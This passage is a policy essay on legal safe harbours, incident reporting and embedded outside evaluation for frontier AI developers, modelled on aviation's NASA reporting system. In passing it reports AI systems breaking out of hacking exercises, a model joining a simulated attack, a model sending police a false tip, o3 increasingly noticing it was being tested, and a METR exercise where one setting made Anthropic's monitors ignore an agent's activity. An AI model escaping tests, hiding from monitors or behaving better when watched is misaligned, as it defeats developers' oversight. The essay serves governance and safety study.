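In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to this crash.

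The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA's concern that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA took over the reports in April 1976, because it had no part in enforcing aviation rules. The terms are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and they offer more than hospitals get from the 2005 Act:

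| | Hospitals under the 2005 Act | Pilots and other aviation staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | A patient safety organisation | NASA |
| How the system protects the reporter | Privilege in most legal proceedings | NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the report for enforcement |
| Penalty waived | None | Fine or licence suspension, but not the finding of a violation |
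| What the protection excludes | Original records, and records kept for other purposes | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and events that show a lack of competence |

If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the responsible agencies with the names attached. Otherwise NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter, and keeps no copy. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the remaining steps. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then adds the most useful reports to a public database, without anything that could identify the people involved, and destroys the originals.

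The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller, and pursue it. The pilot can use the strip to avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Because the new finding stays on record, the pilot probably couldn't get another waiver for a violation in the next five years.

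The pilot must also have reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of it. The "should have been aware" standard, a form of constructive knowledge, prevents a pilot who ignored obvious signs of a violation from claiming the waiver months later.

Pilots don't always get the waiver. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, from a law firm, discusses a case in which a federal board agreed that a pilot's conduct wasn't deliberate but held that it wasn't inadvertent either, so the pilot got no waiver.

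NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to continue collecting reports, predicts a significant loss of safety data if the protections disappear. That seems likely, but NASA has never run the system without them, so the prediction hasn't been tested directly. The system is also better evidence about disclosure than about search. A pilot who has descended too low often knows it without any investigation, and the waiver encourages the pilot to report it. An AI developer deciding whether to search old logs doesn't yet know whether there is anything to report.

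### Why a rising number of reports can be good news

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general-aviation pilots, and 1,302 from flight attendants. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent most of the rest.

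Reports to NASA's aviation safety system have risen 25-fold since 1976 because more people know about the system and reporting has become easier, not because flying has become 25 times as dangerous. NASA's upper estimate in 2025 was that about 107,100 of 126,000 reports a year would come through airlines that forward their staff's reports electronically. If another large airline began doing this, the number of reports would rise without any change in safety.

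Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. Reports to NASA dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which collects reports from charter companies, received 210 in January 2025 and 146 in June, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season, safer flying or better training might explain the fall, but adds that members may also have been reporting less. Recorded violations fell from six to zero over the same months, which is consistent with both safer flying and less reporting.

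NASA's reports are useful even though their number doesn't measure safety, because a single report can reveal a hazard that somebody can fix. One report led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. After another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted warning that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA issued 36 alerts of this kind in February 2026. An AI regulator could likewise use incident reports to warn other developers about a faulty test environment, without ranking companies by how many they had filed.

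### How far the lessons apply to AI

NASA notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft to the same airports, so a report without a name, airline or date could have come from any of them. But only a handful of companies could file a report about a frontier AI model. If the report describes a model that submitted visa applications, anyone who follows the industry will soon work out which company it came from, even with the name removed.

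An employee of an AI developer is in a position closer to a pilot's. A company with thousands of staff can offer some anonymity, and an outside body could delete names from reports, as NASA does. But perhaps only five people worked on a particular test, and their managers would recognise the test from its description. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed gives staff a reason to want protection from their employer, which a waiver of government fines would not provide. The FAA can promise pilots a great deal because it controls the penalty they fear most, but fines are a small part of what AI developers fear.

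Serious events are also less frequent in AI. A quarter of Medicare patients suffer harm, so the Inspector General could learn a lot from a sample of 770 patients. Anthropic's July log review found only three incidents in about 141,000 test runs. At that rate, an auditor would have to review the same number of randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding even one incident. Automated review makes a sample of that size practical, but Anthropic's tool missed some transcripts, so the auditor would also have to check for missed transcripts.

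Near misses are probably much more common, and AI most resembles pre-1976 aviation in this area. Several developers' models broke out of hacking exercises run by the same testing company, for the same reasons. An early warning from one developer could have protected the others, as United's experience could have protected TWA's passengers. The case for giving AI developers a NASA-style reporting body is strongest for such events, because other developers can learn about a fault in a shared test environment without knowing whose model exposed it.

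## Legal protection for AI developers who look and report

If the hypothetical developer runs its two-week biological test and gets a bad result, it may face bad press, lawsuits, fines, demands from a regulator and a delayed release. No single legal protection removes all of these, so a safe harbour has to combine several, most of which take something away from victims, regulators or the public.

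### Five kinds of protection

| Protection | Cost it removes | Costs it leaves | Effect on the biological test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from the public | Bad press and lost customers | Lawsuits, fines, a regulator's demands | Avoids headlines, unless the result also has to appear in the release summary |
| Audit privilege | Some of the risk of losing a lawsuit | Bad press, fines, lawsuits based on other evidence | Keeps the report from victims of a later attack, but perhaps not the test transcripts |
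| Penalty immunity | Fines | Bad press, lawsuits, delay | Very little, since a bad result usually breaks no rule |
| A bar on using the report for enforcement | Penalties that rest on the report | Cases based on other evidence, other agencies, lawsuits | Prevents a fine, but the regulator can still ask for safeguards |
| Anonymised or pooled reports | Public blame for one company | Guesses about the source, action by a regulator that knows the name | Warns other developers, who may work out whose model it was |

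California already keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Confidentiality could do a lot to keep disclosure mandates from discouraging the search for dangerous findings. In the earlier illustration of Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to tell buyers reduced the value of a test to the firm from 0.098 to 0.04. If firms have to tell only the regulator, buyers know no more than they would without a duty, so the test is still worth 0.098 as long as the regulator does nothing that costs the firm money. The mandate then deters no tests, but it doesn't help buyers either. Confidentiality is also unsuitable when a model breaks into an organisation's systems, because that organisation needs to know.

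Audit privilege is harder to design for AI than for hospitals. A patient's medical chart exists whether or not anyone investigates, and it remains available to the patient. The transcripts of the two-week test exist only because the developer ran the test, so legislators would have to decide whether they count as analysis or as original records. If the privilege covers the transcripts, victims of a later attack could lose the best evidence that the developer knew of the danger. If it doesn't, it protects little more than the memo interpreting them, which may not reassure the developer's lawyers.

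Logs of ordinary use are clearly original records, but they could be much less useful to a plaintiff if privilege protected the list of suspicious ones. The plaintiff would then have to repeat the search, and Anthropic's wider review covered roughly 481 million transcripts.

Penalty immunity would matter more in Europe, where fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, than in the American states. But it could still help an American developer that repeats an old test with stronger elicitation and discovers that its published safety claims were wrong. The state laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the developer may not want to argue in court that its statements qualify. Waiving penalties for companies that promptly correct their own claims would remove a reason not to repeat the test.

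A narrow bar on using developers' reports for enforcement stops the regulator only from citing the report itself. A wide bar also excludes evidence the regulator finds by following up the report, such as the emails of an engineer named in it. Developers would have little reason to trust the narrow version, since a candid report makes other evidence easy to find. Under the wide version, the regulator might have to prove that it would have found its evidence anyway, and a company could escape any penalty for an incident by reporting it first.

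Even broad legal protection must leave the regulator free to address the danger a developer reports. If the regulator learns that a model could help with a biological attack, it must be able to ask for safeguards before release. The resulting delay may hurt the hypothetical developer more than any other consequence of disclosure, and no defensible protection can prevent that delay.

Anonymised and pooled reports are most useful for faults that several developers share. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an existing channel of this kind, an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about security flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it. The institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, so it is hard to tell whether it has prompted any developer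 to look harder for such problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats such sharing and incident reporting as separate channels for getting information to those who can act on it.

### Proposals from 2024 and 2026

The search-deterrence argument appears in a single sentence of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and nine co-authors. They warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They list this concern alongside three others that might keep developers from reporting: losing trade secrets, damaging their reputation, and taking risks that their competitors avoid.

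The proposal deals with trade secrets by sending different information to different recipients. Only government would receive details of a model's design and training. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. This condition gives developers a reason to join, but a developer that tested very little could presumably meet it with a few trivial reports.

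To protect reputations, the proposal would remove company names from some reports before other developers and experts saw them, though the government would still know the names. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to infer the developer from the evaluations it ran.

Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would discourage a company from leaving the scheme after its first bad result. But someone would have to judge good faith, and a developer that had quietly skipped a difficult test might look much like one that had nothing to report.

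These measures could work under a voluntary scheme. For a statutory scheme, the proposal adds a safe harbour from liability arising from participation, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. It would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests approved auditors could help detect. It doesn't specify which kinds of liability the safe harbour should cover. The environmental model is a doubtful precedent, since neither privilege nor immunity measurably increased auditing among large American firms.

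The proposal's list of biological information would help regulators detect weak elicitation. A developer would report how it ran its tests, how many people took part and what expertise they had, and how it fine-tuned the model for testing. A regulator could then see that the hypothetical developer had used only written questions.

The Hugging Face attack prompted a more recent proposal, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. Kara argues that existing rules don't reliably get incidents reported or investigated. California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU received a notification, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

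Kara recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. The other six recommendations would mostly impose more duties:

- Developers would have to report near misses.
- They would also have to report incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- It would become easier to trace an AI agent's actions to their source.
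- Rules would specify which data developers must preserve.
- Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them and that the industry learned from the incident.

If a duty to report near misses made developers reluctant to look for them, the safe harbour could offset that reluctance. Better tracing would also help, because a developer gains less by ignoring its logs if an outsider is likely to identify its model.

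The California decision suggests that a safe harbour should also cover voluntary reports, because one limited to compulsory reports would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

A pilot could also provide some of the missing evidence on whether disclosure mandates discourage developers from searching, if its designers measured search effort as well as reports. An increase in reports might only mean that developers were disclosing things they already knew. The regulator could also record how many transcripts developers reviewed and how many hours outside specialists spent testing, before and after the protection began. It could protect some kinds of finding first and compare them with the rest. With only about half a dozen developers, the results would still be rough.

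### The White House advice of November 2026

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the force also threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report and resolve them. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published their own incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Other developers could reasonably have concluded that disclosure invites an investigation.

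Five weeks after its warning, the task force seemed to change course. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that task force officials, at a closed meeting on 12 November, advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. An unnamed administration official said that older standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on the sharing of important information. The official was concerned that companies might withhold what they knew, which is different from choosing not to find out.

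The public account of the meeting was narrower. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) cites an official statement that connects legal protection with critical infrastructure, which includes banks and energy companies. For AI developers, the statement mentions only progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials may have discussed more than they announced. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters described a discussion of options, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. By early December, no agency appeared to have announced a limit on liability.

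A developer therefore can't rely on the advice yet. Even if every federal agency followed it, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the EU's AI Office could still take action against the developer. The advice also concerns cyber incidents, so it might not cover the biological test.

The FTC's response would matter most. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies' liability under consumer-protection law extends to what their AI agents do, whereas criminal hacking laws may not reach that far.

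If reports lost their protection when the 12-month period ended, an agency could then use the ones still in its files. Developers that expected this might report only minor incidents during the period. A better rule would permanently protect any report filed in that time.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for certain kinds of network monitoring and for sharing technical information about cyber threats. Goodwin (2026) notes that the act has repeatedly lapsed and that Congress has renewed it only temporarily. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. If AI developers had similarly temporary protection, a developer starting a long search of old logs couldn't be sure that it would still be protected when it found something.

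### What victims and regulators could lose

Suppose eight out of ten developers would run the biological test without an audit privilege, and all ten would run it with one. The privilege then adds two tests but keeps the results of the other eight out of court. Victims benefit only if the two extra tests lead to repairs that prevent attacks. If fear of lawsuits deters few developers from testing, the privilege leaves victims worse off. Nobody has measured how many developers this fear deters.

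Liability gives developers a reason to comply with other rules, and a safe harbour could weaken that reason. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop in a framework for governing frontier AI. This concern applies less to a narrow safe harbour that leaves developers liable for severe harm.

The American government's reliance on existing law makes the objection more serious. In October, Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability laws would work better than new AI rules. If liability is to replace regulation, limiting it removes much of the remaining legal constraint on developers. But it is unclear how much liability developers already face. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told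 Eastland that the law is unsettled on whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

A company could also abuse a safe harbour by pretending to have just discovered a problem it already knew about. Suppose staff discover in March that a safeguard doesn't work, and the company does nothing. In November a journalist starts asking questions, so the company orders an audit, finds the fault again and reports it within the deadline. If the safe harbour's deadline runs from the audit, the company escapes the consequences of eight months of inaction. Another company might file thousands of pages covering every minor fault, hoping that any later lawsuit would involve something it had already reported.

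Critics also worry that lower penalties will make developers less careful. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing an incident that carries a $100 million penalty, and outsiders would expose one incident in five. If it doesn't search its logs, its expected penalty is $2 million. If it searches, finds any incident and reports it, its expected penalty is $10 million. A safe harbour that cut the penalty for reported incidents to $20 million would lower that to $2 million, so searching would no longer increase the expected penalty.

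The lower penalty gives developers less reason to be careful if they would have searched and reported anyway, because they now expect to pay $2 million instead of $10 million. Developers that would have ignored their logs expect to pay $2 million either way, so they have as much reason to prevent incidents as before. Better detection by outsiders reduces this problem by allowing a higher penalty for reported incidents. If outsiders exposed half of all incidents, that penalty could be $50 million without discouraging search.

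### Whether written records make developers careful

The strongest argument against audit privilege is that companies are more careful when their records could end up in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes 15 policies for producing evidence about AI risks, most of which require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments, security measures or use of computing power. If courts and the public can examine these records, developers have a reason to manage their risks well enough that the records won't embarrass them. The paper calls this the "7D effect", short for the duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds. "Discoverable" means that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the document.

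They also propose letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers. If most of its competitors had run long biological tests with outside specialists, a developer that had used only written questions would look careless. The comparison would penalise developers for skipping tests, which ordinary disclosure duties seldom do. Casper and colleagues surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none had such a rule. An audit privilege that covered test results would make the comparison impossible, because the competitors' records would be unavailable too.

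But the threat of a lawsuit may also make companies document fewer risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may implicate the company in a later lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost after discussing risks in internal documents. They conclude that developers will suppress such records unless the law requires documentation.

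Requiring a record doesn't determine how much the developer puts in it. A developer that had to document its biological testing could write two careful pages, have its lawyers edit them and leave the specialists' doubts unwritten. It would comply with the rule, but its own engineers would have less to learn from. This reply uses the same evidence as the original argument, since a company that improves its safety out of fear of its own documents may also leave things out of them.

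The 7D effect should be stronger when the required contents are specific. A developer can easily make "a description of testing" vague, but it can't report how many specialists worked on the tests, for how long and with what methods without doing the work or lying. Casper and colleagues support their argument with legal advice and a court case, but neither shows whether documentation duties make companies more careful on balance. The experience of hospitals and polluters doesn't answer that question either.

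Legislators could keep legally required documents available to courts while creating a privilege for the analysis in any extra investigation a developer chose to conduct. Developers would then have a reason to label ordinary work as extra investigation, so the rule would have to list the required records clearly enough for a judge to tell the difference.

### Conditions for a defensible safe harbour

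A safe harbour that answered these objections would need conditions such as the following:

1. **The developer comes forward first.** It must report before an outsider exposes the problem or an investigation begins. If employees already knew of the problem, the deadline runs from when they knew, even if a later audit found it again.
2. **It reports promptly.** A short preliminary report is due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that there is a problem, and a full one within about a month.
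3. **It warns anyone affected.** Confidentiality never justifies keeping a victim uninformed.
4. **It corrects or contains the problem.** If nobody knows how to remove a dangerous ability, restricting access to the model is enough.
5. **It preserves the evidence.** Logs and test transcripts remain available to courts. The privilege covers only the developer's analysis of them.
6. **It describes how it looked.** The report must state the methods, effort and expertise involved, so that a careless test doesn't earn full protection.
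7. **It has not been reckless or dishonest.** The safe harbour excludes deliberate violations, false reports, repeated failures to fix the same fault, and decisions to go ahead despite a known serious danger.

In return, the developer would get confidentiality from the public, a large reduction in fines and a permanent promise that the agency wouldn't use the report to penalise it. Victims could still claim compensation, and the regulator could still order safeguards. The promise would have to bind both state and federal agencies, or developers would still fear penalties from any agency that hadn't agreed.

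The reporting deadline should run from when the developer discovers a problem, not from when the problem occurred. Hoefer observes that the false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police involved at least three different clocks. If protection depended on the time since the model sent the tip in July, developers would have less incentive to search older records. Counting from late September, when Anthropic detected the tip, would penalise slow reporting without punishing the developer for having searched.

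The recklessness exclusion would be the hardest to apply. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after several warnings, but says its leaders hadn't understood them. If a court treated every missed warning as recklessness, developers would have little confidence in the safe harbour. If it required proof that a senior executive understood the danger, staff might avoid telling executives about it. One solution would be to deny protection if the developer had knowingly ignored its own incident procedures.

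Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its test and learns after two weeks that the model gives substantial help with a biological attack. It sends the regulator a preliminary report within 72 hours, keeps the transcripts, adds safeguards and repeats the most important parts of the test before release. The safe harbour would protect it from a fine over its earlier reassuring claims, if it had made those claims honestly, and would keep the report out of the press. The developer would lose the protection if it released the model unchanged. The law would also need to let the developer withhold sensitive details from its public release summary.

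The release would probably still be late, and a developer that used only the written questions could avoid the delay without needing protection. The safe harbour reduces the legal risk of running the test but doesn't penalise skipping it.

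## Compulsory testing and outside testers

A safe harbour lets the hypothetical developer skip its two-week biological test, whereas a minimum testing requirement could make the test compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information about their products. They leave such regulation out of their model because it would be difficult if the government doesn't know what a test costs each firm.

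In the earlier illustration of their model, the test is worth at most 0.08 to society, but half the firms would have to pay 0.15 for it, so a minimum testing requirement for every firm would waste money at half of them. This matters less for AI because a two-week test costs little compared with the damage from a biological attack. Requiring it is probably worthwhile even where it is unusually expensive.

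A bigger problem is that regulators leave some risks out of the tests they require. The American rule on bicycle brakes, which doesn't account for heavier riders, also doesn't make manufacturers test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A maker that suspected its mattresses gave off poisonous smoke would still have a reason not to find out.

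### What a floor for AI has to specify

A law that told developers to "test for biological risks" would change little for the hypothetical developer, which could comply with its written questions. To require the longer test, legislators have to settle six matters:

| Matter | What a developer might do if the law is silent | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Test for hazards it expects not to find | A list that a public body can extend |
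| Model versions | Test only the finished model, with safeguards on | Also test versions from training, versions without safeguards, and models for internal use |
| Elicitation | Use written questions | Use specialists, tools and fine-tuning for a minimum time |
| Timing | Test in the last weeks before release | Test before internal use, at set intervals and after major changes |
| Testers | Use its own staff | Have outsiders repeat some of the tests |
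| Records | Keep a summary | Keep transcripts, methods and failed attempts |

A test of only the finished model could miss signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on how these signs can increase during training and then disappear from view. During one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which the model's outputs mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

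Legislators also have to decide how precisely to describe each test. Inspectors can easily check compliance with a rule as precise as the one for bicycles, but such a rule leaves gaps. A rule that calls for "state-of-the-art" methods keeps up as methods improve, but developers and regulators can disagree about what it requires. Precise rules for AI would soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

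### The European requirements in practice

The main existing minimum requirement for testing is in the EU, where the AI Act obliges developers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice asks signatories to elicit as much from the model during testing as a realistic attacker could. It also requires them to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, unless, for example, the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

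Under these rules, the hypothetical developer would struggle to argue that its written questions are state of the art when its own staff consider them a poor guide. But the EU's AI Office would first have to find out what the staff thought.

There is little public evidence on how developers apply the requirements or how strictly the AI Office checks compliance. The power to fine developers is only a few months old, and the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI concerns an incident rather than a missing test.

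Developers' safety frameworks suggest that they expect to keep a lot of discretion over outside testing. Anthropic's framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside evaluations so far have given testers remote access to a model but not to the developer's internal systems. Such an evaluation might satisfy a rule that requires only an outside test, but it would reveal little about how the developer monitors the models its own staff use.

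### Weak tests, minimum effort and unlisted dangers

A developer can meet a minimum testing requirement and still learn little if its tests are weak. To address this, the requirement could specify the effort, such as the number of specialists, their hours and their tools. A regulator can check those details, but they don't show whether the specialists tried hard.

Outsiders could repeat a few of the tests and compare their results with the developer's. Suppose the developer reports that untrained volunteers using its model completed 20% of the steps in a harmless stand-in for a weapons task, but an outside team finds that similar volunteers using the same model complete 45%. The regulator could then make the developer redo all its biological tests, including those the outsiders hadn't checked. If the regulator chose at random which tests the outsiders repeat, the developer would have a reason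 to try hard on every one.

Developers may also run only the required tests, because a disclosure mandate still discourages any others. Suppose a developer used to spend four weeks testing for hazards that a new testing requirement covers and two weeks looking for others. If passing the required tests is enough to satisfy customers, the developer has little to gain from the other two weeks and might find problems it has to disclose, so it may drop them. Drug companies likewise decide whether to run optional trials once a medicine is on sale.

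Nobody can list every danger in advance. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee could change a single setting to relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that the system wasn't monitoring subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, and Anthropic fixed that within a day. A list of tests set by law is very unlikely to have covered either flaw.

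Standard tests can also miss a well-known danger. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", although the model tended strongly to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

### Periodic tests and compulsory records

Arnold and Llerena prefer periodic reports to reports tied to a release, which makes sense for the hypothetical developer with only five weeks left. If it had to test its most capable model every three months, it could have run the biological test on an earlier version, leaving more time for safeguards if the result was bad. Periodic testing also costs the developer less per test, because a test that isn't holding up a launch doesn't delay sales.

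In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their proposal for benchmark scores at least every 90 days. Complex benchmarks are hard to run reliably, and the most capable models may be nearing the maximum score, which would make the results less informative. The first problem seems manageable, since developers already publish such scores when they release a model, but the second means somebody has to keep replacing the benchmarks.

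A fixed schedule also gives a developer time to tidy its documents before an inspection. Unannounced visits avoid this, but can be expensive if the developer has to pause a large training run. Reviews after major changes or incidents depend on the developer reporting them. A developer that chooses when to invite a review may do so mainly when it expects a good result, which is another form of search deterrence. The embedded-assessments paper therefore favours permanent on-site evaluators, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

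If developers must keep logs, an investigator can read them later even if the developer never does. This gives developers less reason to stay ignorant, since an investigator may find what they chose not to look for.

Investigators need more than logs, however. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six. They reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI they used for the analysis cost about $400,000. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

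### Two proposals for outsiders with inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess one system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

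Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They say the leading developers should soon reach the second, which requires more access and less reliance on the company's word. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good audit today can't rule out that a developer has concealed something important, such as an informal test with a bad result.

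They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, findings about the hypothetical developer's model would expire if the company gave the model new tools.

The September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues describes how outsiders could work inside a company. It recommends that evaluators:

- get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers;
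- cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on what those agents can reach, and the alignment of models during training and use;
- receive any further information they ask for, unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse;
- publish detailed reports at least every three months, and say whether any redactions matter to their conclusions.

Outside evaluators' right to request more information and access would do the most to counter search deterrence. An evaluator who saw only written questions about biology could ask for the staff's comments on them or for access to run a better test. The developer would then have to explain a refusal, whereas without outside evaluators it could skip the test unnoticed.

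The paper also recommends that serious unresolved concerns go to the developer's board. It suggests eventually reporting the worst ones to a government body, but says this will probably be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR came closest to this model in 2026, when it worked at Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

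METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. If the central estimate is right, a 90-day reporting interval now covers about as much progress as six months did in the earlier period.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers can't check most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to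 speed up their own work.

That reason is plausible, because rivals would benefit from knowing exactly what had made Anthropic's research faster. But outsiders have to trust METR's account of the missing evidence. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that readers can identify evaluators who are too friendly to the company. Cotra works at METR, whose own report six weeks later could not meet that standard.

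Earlier METR reviews had lost less to redaction. Sato, writing for METR about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although older terms let the company veto the whole review. But that review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Deeper access gives the developer more to withhold, so it may produce better-informed conclusions that readers are less able to check.

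METR still published unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The review also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Without the private version, outsiders couldn't have known how close to two the company thought it was.

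The finding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches roughly twice its earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's report may not have prompted the statement, since Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold very soon.

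### Whether developers would admit outsiders who publish

Some developers have already agreed to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman followed for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also kept working with METR after a harsh review in May, in which METR (2026) said an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

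But these commitments came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and developers could withdraw them. Voluntary schemes also put cautious companies at a disadvantage, because developers that admit outside testers take on legal and reputational risks that those refusing them avoid. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could reduce the number of participants and the depth of access. The legal risk is real, since a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

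They consider an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. This may protect the developer less than it seems to. In the earlier illustration, a firm can conceal a bad result because buyers can't tell it from a firm that never tested. If everyone knows a firm has tested, buyers will assume a blocked report was bad, and the firm will earn 0.01, the same as if it had published.

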